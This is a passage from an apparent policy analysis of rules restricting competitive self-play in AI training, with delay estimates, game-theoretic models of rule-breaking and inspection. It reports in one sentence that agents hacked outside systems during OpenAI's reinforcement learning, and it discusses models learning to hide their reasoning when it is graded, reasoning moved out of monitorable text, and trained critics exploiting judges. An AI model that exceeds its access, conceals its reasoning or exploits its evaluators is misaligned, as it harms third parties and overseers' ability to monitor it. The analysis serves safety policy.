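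Brown's experience suggests that negotiation is a weaker case for competition than it seems. Brown built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker and then worked on Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate and form alliances. Brown first tried to compute an equilibrium strategy for Diplomacy, as for poker, but this didn't work well, because a player needs other people's cooperation and has to adapt to how they play. Brown compares it to speaking English at a table where everyone else is speaking French. Cicero eventually ranked among the top 10% of human players.

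Even in poker, an unbeatable strategy wins less from weak players than a human expert would. According to Brown, an expert can learn how an opponent plays within about a dozen hands, whereas poker programs of the mid-2010s needed roughly 10,000. A model that negotiates with people may therefore gain more from learning about people than from practice against copies of itself, and confinement would forbid only the self-play.

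### Work with neither a verifier nor an opponent

Much of what people ask general-purpose models for, such as advice, plans and reports, can't be checked by a program or judged by whether it beats an opponent. Self-play on these tasks has to rely on another model's judgement, which the model being trained can learn to exploit, so a developer probably loses little by giving up self-play there.

Methods without an opponent seem to work here too. Brown's example is OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that writes research reports. No program can determine which report is best, but people can tell a good one from a mediocre one, and Brown thinks that is enough to keep improving the model. The example shows that reinforcement learning can work on tasks that are hard to verify, but the interview doesn't describe how OpenAI trained Deep Research, so self-play could have contributed.

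Competition in which models criticize each other's work might become more valuable as models produce work that is too long or too difficult for people to check. Sutskever told Patel that self-play had come into use in a different form, and mentioned debate, in which models argue before a judge; prover-verifier training, in which one model tries to convince another that a solution is right; and judges with an incentive to find mistakes.

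Whether the rivalry ban would forbid a critic depends on the rewards. If one copy of a model writes a report, another copy criticises it, and each objection raises the critic's reward and lowers the writer's, then the ban applies, because the critic can gain by making the writer fail, perhaps with an unfair objection. A developer could instead have people check the objections, reward the critic only for accurate ones and score the writer separately. That would satisfy the ban but take more human time. Losing critics that need little human time may be the ban's largest effect on capability that current experiments don't measure.

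### What developers have said about their own training

Keeping self-play out of general-purpose models would take away a method that works if leading models already depend on it, but would only rule out an option if they don't. Public remarks from 2025 only partly settle whether they do.

In June 2025, Brown said OpenAI had a team working on systems of several agents, and that it was interested in both cooperation and competition between them. Brown wouldn't describe the method, except to say it was very different from earlier work, much of which relied too heavily on rules of thumb.

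That October, Brown gave a lecture comparing the development of AlphaGo and language models. Notes by sha-huang (2025), in *Lecture 06*, list three steps: training on human data, using a lot of computation to choose a move or an answer, and self-play. Language models had taken the first two steps, but the entry for the third reads "don't have that piece yet". Brown also warned that people's intuitions about self-play come from games like Go and chess, and that many of its attractive properties disappear elsewhere. A month later, Sutskever said he believed developers were using adversarial setups, such as models that act as judges and look for mistakes.

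These remarks suggest that competitive self-play was not a major source of language models' abilities up to late 2025. They are too old to settle how developers trained the leading models of late 2026.

### From extra computation to delay

A developer that needs more computation can pay for it or wait. The length of the wait depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, it falls by gᵗ in t years. A restricted developer with a fixed budget therefore reaches the ability that an unrestricted one has today when gᵗ = k, which gives

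t = ln k / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates g by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It then compares models within three families of Meta's LLaMA. Models in a family shared algorithms and data, so differences in their capability came from computation. Multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 to a model's capability on average. Across the industry, the best models gained about 0.297 a year that extra computation didn't explain. To gain as much from computation alone, a developer would have had to multiply its computation by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which is the central estimate of g.

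The uncertainty is large. Ho and colleagues get from 1 to 50, depending on the model family and the statistical error, and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives 20. An older estimate for pretraining, using data from 2012 to 2023, was 3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025 when it includes training after pretraining. That range may be too high, because a few models that used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability strongly influence it.

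The table shows the delay in days for several values of each quantity.

| Extra computation | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.2 | 61 | 37 | 22 | 16 |
| k = 2 | 230 | 141 | 84 | 62 |
| k = 5 | 535 | 328 | 196 | 143 |

If g were 1, at the bottom of the range, algorithms wouldn't improve and waiting would never help.

These delays would be shorter for two reasons. First, developers' budgets grow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on AI progress, cites an estimate that training computation has historically increased three to four times a year. If k is 2 and g is 6, budget growth of 3.5 times a year cuts the delay from 141 days to 83. Second, self-play affects only part of training. Suppose that reinforcement learning takes a quarter of the computation and a restriction doubles that part. The total then rises by only 25%, and at a g of 6 the delay is about 45 days,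 even without budget growth. The quarter is illustrative, because the share varies between models and developers seldom publish it.

Progress also seems to have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data, judging by the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain analysed. If g has risen, a restricted developer would catch up in fewer days, but the field would also advance further each day, so the developer could still give up as much capability as before.

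### If the gap keeps growing

The formula assumes that k stays the same from year to year. Self-play could instead make a developer improve faster, in which case the gap would widen for as long as the restriction lasted.

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering, show how much one training method can matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The forum user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too.

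nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Others attribute its acceleration to AI agents that help with programming. If the first explanation is right, the episode gives a sense of scale. A developer that adopts a pace-doubling method a year late ends up half a year behind, measured at the new pace, and then stays level with that gap or closes it. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, and it did catch up. A developer that never adopts the method falls another half-year behind with every year that passes.

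All three rules allow reasoning training, so this doesn't predict the effect of confinement. No published result suggests that competitive self-play would affect a leading model this much, but if it did, the table would greatly underestimate the delays.

### Low, middle and high cases

The next table applies the formula to each rule, using g = 6. Here k refers to all of a developer's training computation. The values of k are assumptions, informed by the small experiments but not calculated from them.

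| Rule | Low | Middle | High | Where a lower ceiling is most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ban | k = 1, no delay | k = 1.1, 19 days | k = 1.2, 37 days | Resisting attackers that adapt |
| Rivalry ban | k = 1, no delay | k = 1.2, 37 days | k = 2, 141 days | The same, and work that needs strong critics |
| Self-play ban | k = 1.2, 37 days | k = 2, 141 days | k = 5, 328 days | The same, and the hardest problems in mathematics and programming |

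For the game ban, the low case is the most plausible in ordinary work. SPIRAL's games added only 1.4 points to a model that had already learned to reason, and developers have many other ways to teach reasoning. The middle and high cases allow for the possibility that games teach useful habits that ordinary problems might not.

The low estimate of the capability lost to a rivalry ban is based on CompassPlay and the bug-planting experiment, in which noncompetitive rewards worked about as well as competitive ones or better. Both trained small models on tasks that a program could check. The middle estimate adds an allowance for losses on the other work that general-purpose models do. The high estimate applies if people can no longer judge most of the work that matters and rival critics are by far the most efficient way to train models on it.

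For the self-play ban, the low case assumes that a different model can write nearly all the problems that a copy would have written. The middle case is somewhat above the 1.6 from theorem proving, which was a minimum for a demanding target. That estimate may be too high for a developer that uses only a small part of its computation for reinforcement learning. The high case assumes that problems from outside sources stop being useful well before the model can no longer learn, and that the developer has to spend heavily to find better ones.

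None of these cases covers a possibility that Brown describes. People today are anatomically much like cave dwellers, but they have built semiconductors and landed on the Moon because billions of people cooperated and competed over thousands of years. Brown thinks large numbers of AI systems doing the same could produce things far beyond what current systems can. If this required training the systems to compete, the rivalry ban could eventually make a developer give up more capability than any number of days can express. But cooperative training, or competition between finished models whose weights don't change, might be enough, and the ban allows both.

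### Results that would change the estimates

A leading developer could measure k for the rivalry ban directly. It would train two copies of a current model with the same computation and the same kinds of task, reward the proposer in one run for the solver's failures and in the other for the solver's progress, and fit a curve to each run. The runs might not have to be very long, because Khatri and colleagues found that curves fitted to the early stages of training closely predicted the rest of a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours. But early results are less trustworthy in self-play, because the tasks keep changing and can get worse late in a run, as Bailey and colleagues found.

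If the two curves coincided, the low case would be right for work that a program can check. If the competitive copy levelled off at a higher score, the developer should give the other copy many more attempts at the problems that only the competitive copy had solved. Success on these extra attempts would suggest a loss of reliability, which more computation can often repair. Any problems it still never solved would be evidence of a lower ceiling, and the delay formula wouldn't apply to them.

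The game ban needs a different experiment, in which a model that already reasons well practises competitive games and then takes tests in unrelated subjects. A gain of around 10 points, similar to the gains of SPIRAL's least-trained models, would mean that even the high-case estimate is too low. For the self-play ban, the most informative experiment would compare a proposer that learns with a separate, equally capable model that writes problems under a good scheduling program. If the separate model did as well, developers could accept the broadest rule and give up little capability.

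To find out whether the gap grows, a developer would have to repeat these comparisons on several generations of models. With g at 6, the delay would stay at about 37 days if k stayed near 1.2. If k rose to 1.5 and then to 2, the delay would grow to 83 days and then to 141.

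## Testing whether confinement would survive competition

Keeping competitive self-play out of its general-purpose models slows a developer down and gives any rival that keeps using it a lead equal to the delay. A rule against this use of self-play will last only if a developer would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from that lead.

### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed to the rule and B is keeping it. If A breaks it, A gains b, for instance by selling a better product. Somebody discovers the breach with probability q, and A then pays a penalty F, such as a fine or lost customers. A also bears a share h of whatever harm its model does. On average, breaking the rule is worth b − qF − h, so A does at least as well by abstaining when

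b ≤ qF + h

In this example, F is 20 and h is 2, with all amounts in units of $100 million. If the gain is 10, q has to be at least (10 − 2)/20, or 0.4. If the gain is 3, a q of 0.05 is enough. If the gain is 2 or less, no detection is needed, because A's share of the harm is at least as large. If the gain is more than 22, A comes out ahead even when it is certain to get caught.

Whether the rule is stable therefore depends largely on the capability estimate. The table uses the delays estimated earlier for the three candidate rules and a purely illustrative value of $8 million for each day of lead.

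| Lead from breaking the rule | Where the estimate comes from | Gain b | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | Game ban, middle case | 1.5 | None |
| 37 days | Rivalry ban, middle case | 3.0 | 5% |
| 141 days | Rivalry ban, high case; self-play ban, middle case | 11.3 | 46% |
| 328 days | Self-play ban, high case | 26.2 | More than 100% |

A day of lead is probably worth more when rivals are close, because it can decide who comes first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. A 37-day lead could matter a lot among these companies.

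The value of h is also doubtful. Nobody has shown that competitive habits spread from games to a model's other work, so a developer could reasonably put its share of the harm near zero. If h is 0, a gain of 3 needs a q of 0.15 instead of 0.05.

The kind of penalty also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two players developing AI over many rounds, where an unsafe player works faster than a safe one. If the unsafe player is found out, it loses that round's benefit to its rival, but against a safe rival it still finishes first and takes the whole final prize. When the prize is large, losing the benefit of a few rounds hardly matters. Similarly, a fine for breaking a self-play rule might not deter a developer that could keep the resulting model. Making the developer withdraw the model would deter it more.

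### Races and trust

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended this kind of reasoning to n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

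Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the disaster risk also rises by ε in the races it wins, which are 1/n of them. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

For example, if two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, e is 1. If μ is also 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If μ is 2 and there are two teams, neither cuts safety at all, because doing so adds too little speed compared with skill.

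Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it helps to direct research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. For self-play, this would mean improving methods such as CompassPlay, which rewards a proposer for the solver's progress. If such methods work as well as competitive ones, b falls and less policing is needed.

The risk in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. An inspector enforcing a self-play rule could therefore do some harm by also revealing to rivals how good a developer's unreleased models are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

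*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the bleaker view. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number representing how intense the rivalry is. A country that slows down alone therefore loses security. But the formula has no term for the damage a dangerous model could do, so the result is the same however dangerous the model is. The paper leaves this out because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and a misaligned AI as a later one.

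For a self-play rule, whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma can depend on detection. Return to A and B, with b at 3, F at 20 and h at 2. Suppose that if only one developer breaks the rule, the other loses 6: 4 in business and 2 as its share of the harm. If both break it, neither gains a lead, and each one's share of the harm rises from 2 to 3. With a 10% chance of detection, A's average results are:

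| | B abstains | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0 | −6 |
| A breaks the rule | −1 | −5 |

A does better by abstaining if B abstains, and by breaking the rule if B breaks it. This is a trust dilemma, in which A should abstain only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to abstain. If the chance of detection is below 5%, each developer does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 15%, each does better by abstaining whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. *The Manhattan Trap* calls an arrangement that achieves this a commitment device.

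Trust matters most in this middle range, and it is easy to lose. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. For instance, a developer that rewards a proposer for planting valid bugs might be within the rule, but a suspicious rival could see this as a breach and break the rule in response.

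Developers don't start from equal positions, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both pause if they both consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if neither does. The intermediate cases are trust dilemmas and a scenario called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage.

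The assumed 15% risk is for the whole race. Only the part that competitive self-play adds matters for confinement, and there is no good estimate of that part. A developer that thinks it is falling behind and that this added risk is small is in the laggard's position.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired up 338 participants in a simple race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference.

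In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result depended on which controls the analysis included. These patterns are only suggestive, because the analysis was exploratory and the players were not running companies. If developers react the same way, one known breach would lead to others, and raising the penalty would deter fewer developers than the formula predicts.

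### Who would break it

A new company has more to gain from breaking the rule than an established one. It also has less to lose, because it has no customers to offend and little revenue that could be taken in fines. If its whole plan depends on the forbidden method, it would have to give up the business to comply.

The clearest candidate is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. David Silver founded it after leaving DeepMind, to pursue the view that AI must learn mainly from its own experience. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April 2026, in Europe's largest seed round, and valued it at $5 billion. Three of the six people it later hired as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that DeepMind trained partly by competitive self-play.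 One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning.

Investors funded this before the company had a product. It still had none in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that partners of the investment firm Sequoia flew to London to meet Silver.

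This shows that the market will pay people to get past human data, but not that those people will use competition to do it. Ineffable has publicly committed to reinforcement learning, but an agent can learn from experience without an opponent. The company could probably work under a ban on rivalry, which would still let it reward a proposer for the solver's progress. It would have much more trouble with a ban on all self-play. Skild AI already uses competitive self-play, training its robot model against copies of itself.

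Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download them and train them further. Most of the published self-play experiments used open models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Even if Alibaba kept the rule, it couldn't stop someone else from training a downloaded Qwen with competitive self-play. The largest of these experiments used 512 processors, which is within reach of many companies. Once the weights are public, nobody can impose the most effective penalty, which is withdrawing the model.

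Alibaba seems unlikely to hold back on AI development, but a large AI budget is not evidence that a developer would use competitive self-play. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence. If competitive self-play adds as little as the small experiments suggest, open-weight developers have no more reason than others to use it.

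### How earlier restraint has fared

The closest precedent is a norm against grading a model's written reasoning during training, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to follow. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to hide what it is doing. Like a limit on self-play, this norm concerns what a developer rewards, which outsiders can't see.

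OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had broken this norm by accident. During some of its reinforcement learning, it had graded the visible reasoning of models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller ones. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy and began improving its internal checks. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

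The norm survived, and the disclosure suggests that a developer will sometimes report its own breach. But OpenAI had already released the affected models by then. If a company can fail to notice that it is grading its models' reasoning, it could also fail to notice that one of its many training environments rewards one copy of a model for another copy's failure.

A second problem arose in September 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carries a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning internally instead of in words. The technique doesn't involve grading the written reasoning, so it technically complies with the norm, but it could make the written reasoning much less useful. Astra's use of it is reportedly limited, but Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research,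 warned that OpenAI could push it much further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of the company's research.

A rivalry ban could erode in the same way, because a developer could comply with the ban's wording while training its model to beat another company's model.

Anthropic's commitments to slow down became less dependent on its rivals. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the company's first pledge, made by June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Anthropic then committed to only one step on its own, letting independent evaluators in. On November 30, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model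 by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

The six-week delay probably has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the median postponement at only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Other research at Anthropic continues during the delay.

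Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. According to the group's model, doing so the whole time AI is taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated a 37-day delay to superintelligence.

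That happens to equal the middle estimate for the rivalry ban. One figure is a forecast for a milestone and the other is the time a developer with a fixed budget needs to catch up, but they suggest that a leading developer will accept a sacrifice of roughly this size on its own, at least as an experiment. The stock market didn't react badly either. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, according to WPXI, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them at the close.

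OpenAI has also stopped work it considered unsafe. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after its agents hacked outside systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. In late September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

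Both companies kept the right to decide when to start again. A developer gives up little by promising such a pause, because it expects the pause to end. Confinement has no end date, and developers could have to give up more to maintain it if competitive methods improve. The norm on visible reasoning, which developers have kept up through several generations of models, is therefore stronger evidence that confinement would survive competition than these pauses are.

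### What an inspector could see

Arms control has mostly limited things that can be counted from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* gives the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions.

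A limit on computation is still easier to check than a limit on method. Large training runs need chips, electricity and money, all of which leave records with other companies. But a permitted reward and a forbidden one may differ by one line of code. In Self-play SWE-RL, the version that rewards any valid bug uses the same processors and software projects as the version that gives a larger reward when the solver fails.

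The two versions also produce models of nearly equal ability, so testing the finished model wouldn't show which one a developer had used. But if the forbidden reward adds almost nothing, a developer has almost no reason to use it secretly. Detection matters where competition brings a large advantage, as it might in defence against hackers. In those cases, an unexplained jump in ability could at least prompt an inspector to ask questions.

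Regulators could start from the documentation that the EU's AI Act already requires. Developers of general-purpose models must record their training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, and the data and computation used, and must give this record to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

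An honest description of training methods should mention that a model practised against copies of itself. But a developer could write "reinforcement learning in automatically generated environments", which is true whether the proposer is cooperative or competitive. To apply a rivalry ban, the AI Office would have to ask for the reward formula of each environment. The developer also writes the documents, so requiring them makes lying riskier but doesn't expose a lie. And since the Act doesn't forbid self-play, a developer that openly described using it would not have broken any rule.

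Evaluators inside the company could see much more. Amodei's September plan would have each leading developer admit outside evaluators permanently, with access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says they would check training pipelines as well as finished models. According to Infobae, they could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company could remove sensitive information. With this access, evaluators could read the reward code, compare the list of training jobs with the computation used, and talk to the people who ran the jobs.

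Suppose evaluators pick 5% of a developer's reinforcement-learning jobs at random and always recognise a breach when they see one. A developer that breaks the rule in a single job has a 5% chance of discovery. If it needs ten jobs, the chance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

These are the detection rates needed for gains of 3 and 10 in the example with a penalty of 20. So fairly light inspection could support a rule that developers lose little by following, provided the list of jobs is complete. A developer would have a strong reason to concentrate a breach in one large job, so evaluators would do better to examine the largest jobs first.

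Access has fallen somewhat short of the promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in but don't give them everything an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. Those secrets probably include the reward formulas and training environments that an inspector of self-play would need. Still, there has been real progress. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and published an estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before.

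Employees may be the best detectors of a breach. If 30 people know about one and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. AI researchers have shown that they will speak out. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. However, Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement of the statement, and signing a statement that one's employer supports is far easier than accusing the employer of cheating.

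### Acting alone, together or under a law

A developer that is the only one to adopt confinement gives up b. On the numbers used here, avoiding its own share of the harm is worth 2, so it would accept the game ban, where b is 1.5, but not the rivalry ban, where b is 3. It might make up the difference in other ways, such as in recruiting. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

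A unilateral rule could also produce information. If a leading developer compared competitive and noncompetitive rewards on a current model and published a small difference, its rivals would learn that they had little to gain by breaking the rule. If the difference were large, publishing it would advertise the forbidden method, so before running the experiment the developer would have to decide what to do with a bad result.

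An industry agreement can make each developer's restraint depend on the others'. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. However, competitors who agree to limit their progress may violate antitrust law, and Infobae says that Amodei's plan would need a US government exemption. A rule about one training method is narrower than a limit on the pace of progress, but competitors would still be agreeing not to use a technique that could improve their products.

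Self-regulation has worked better in some industries than others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* compares the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. Without such a regulator, an agreement on self-play would rely on the threat that if one company dropped the rule, others would too. That threat would do little to deter a new company, which may never have joined the agreement.

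A law would cover new companies as well. It could require developers to open their reward code to inspectors. It could also protect employees who report breaches and set penalties large enough to deter them, including withdrawal of the model. But developers may follow the wording of the law without serving its purpose. Mowshowitz expects that a determined company could game the risk reports Amodei wants to make mandatory, and says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for a state law and another that it follows in practice. Legislators would also have to define competition between copies of a model precisely enough to cover Self-play SWE-RL's usual reward without outlawing ordinary reinforcement learning, then amend the definition as methods change.

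National laws don't bind foreign developers, but this matters less when a rule causes only a short delay. According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rivalry ban delays American developers by 37 days, they could obey it and stay ahead even if no Chinese developer did, provided their lead is longer than that. A self-play ban that delayed them by 328 days would use up nearly all of even a 12-month lead. A rule with a shorter delay would eventually do the same if the delay grew with each generation of models.

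An international agreement would avoid this, but the political prospects are poor. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. It centres on verification because the parties don't trust each other. A rule on self-play would be hard to enforce as a separate treaty. Adding it to an agreement like this one would be more practical, because inspectors would already be checking large training runs and could also ask to see the reward code.
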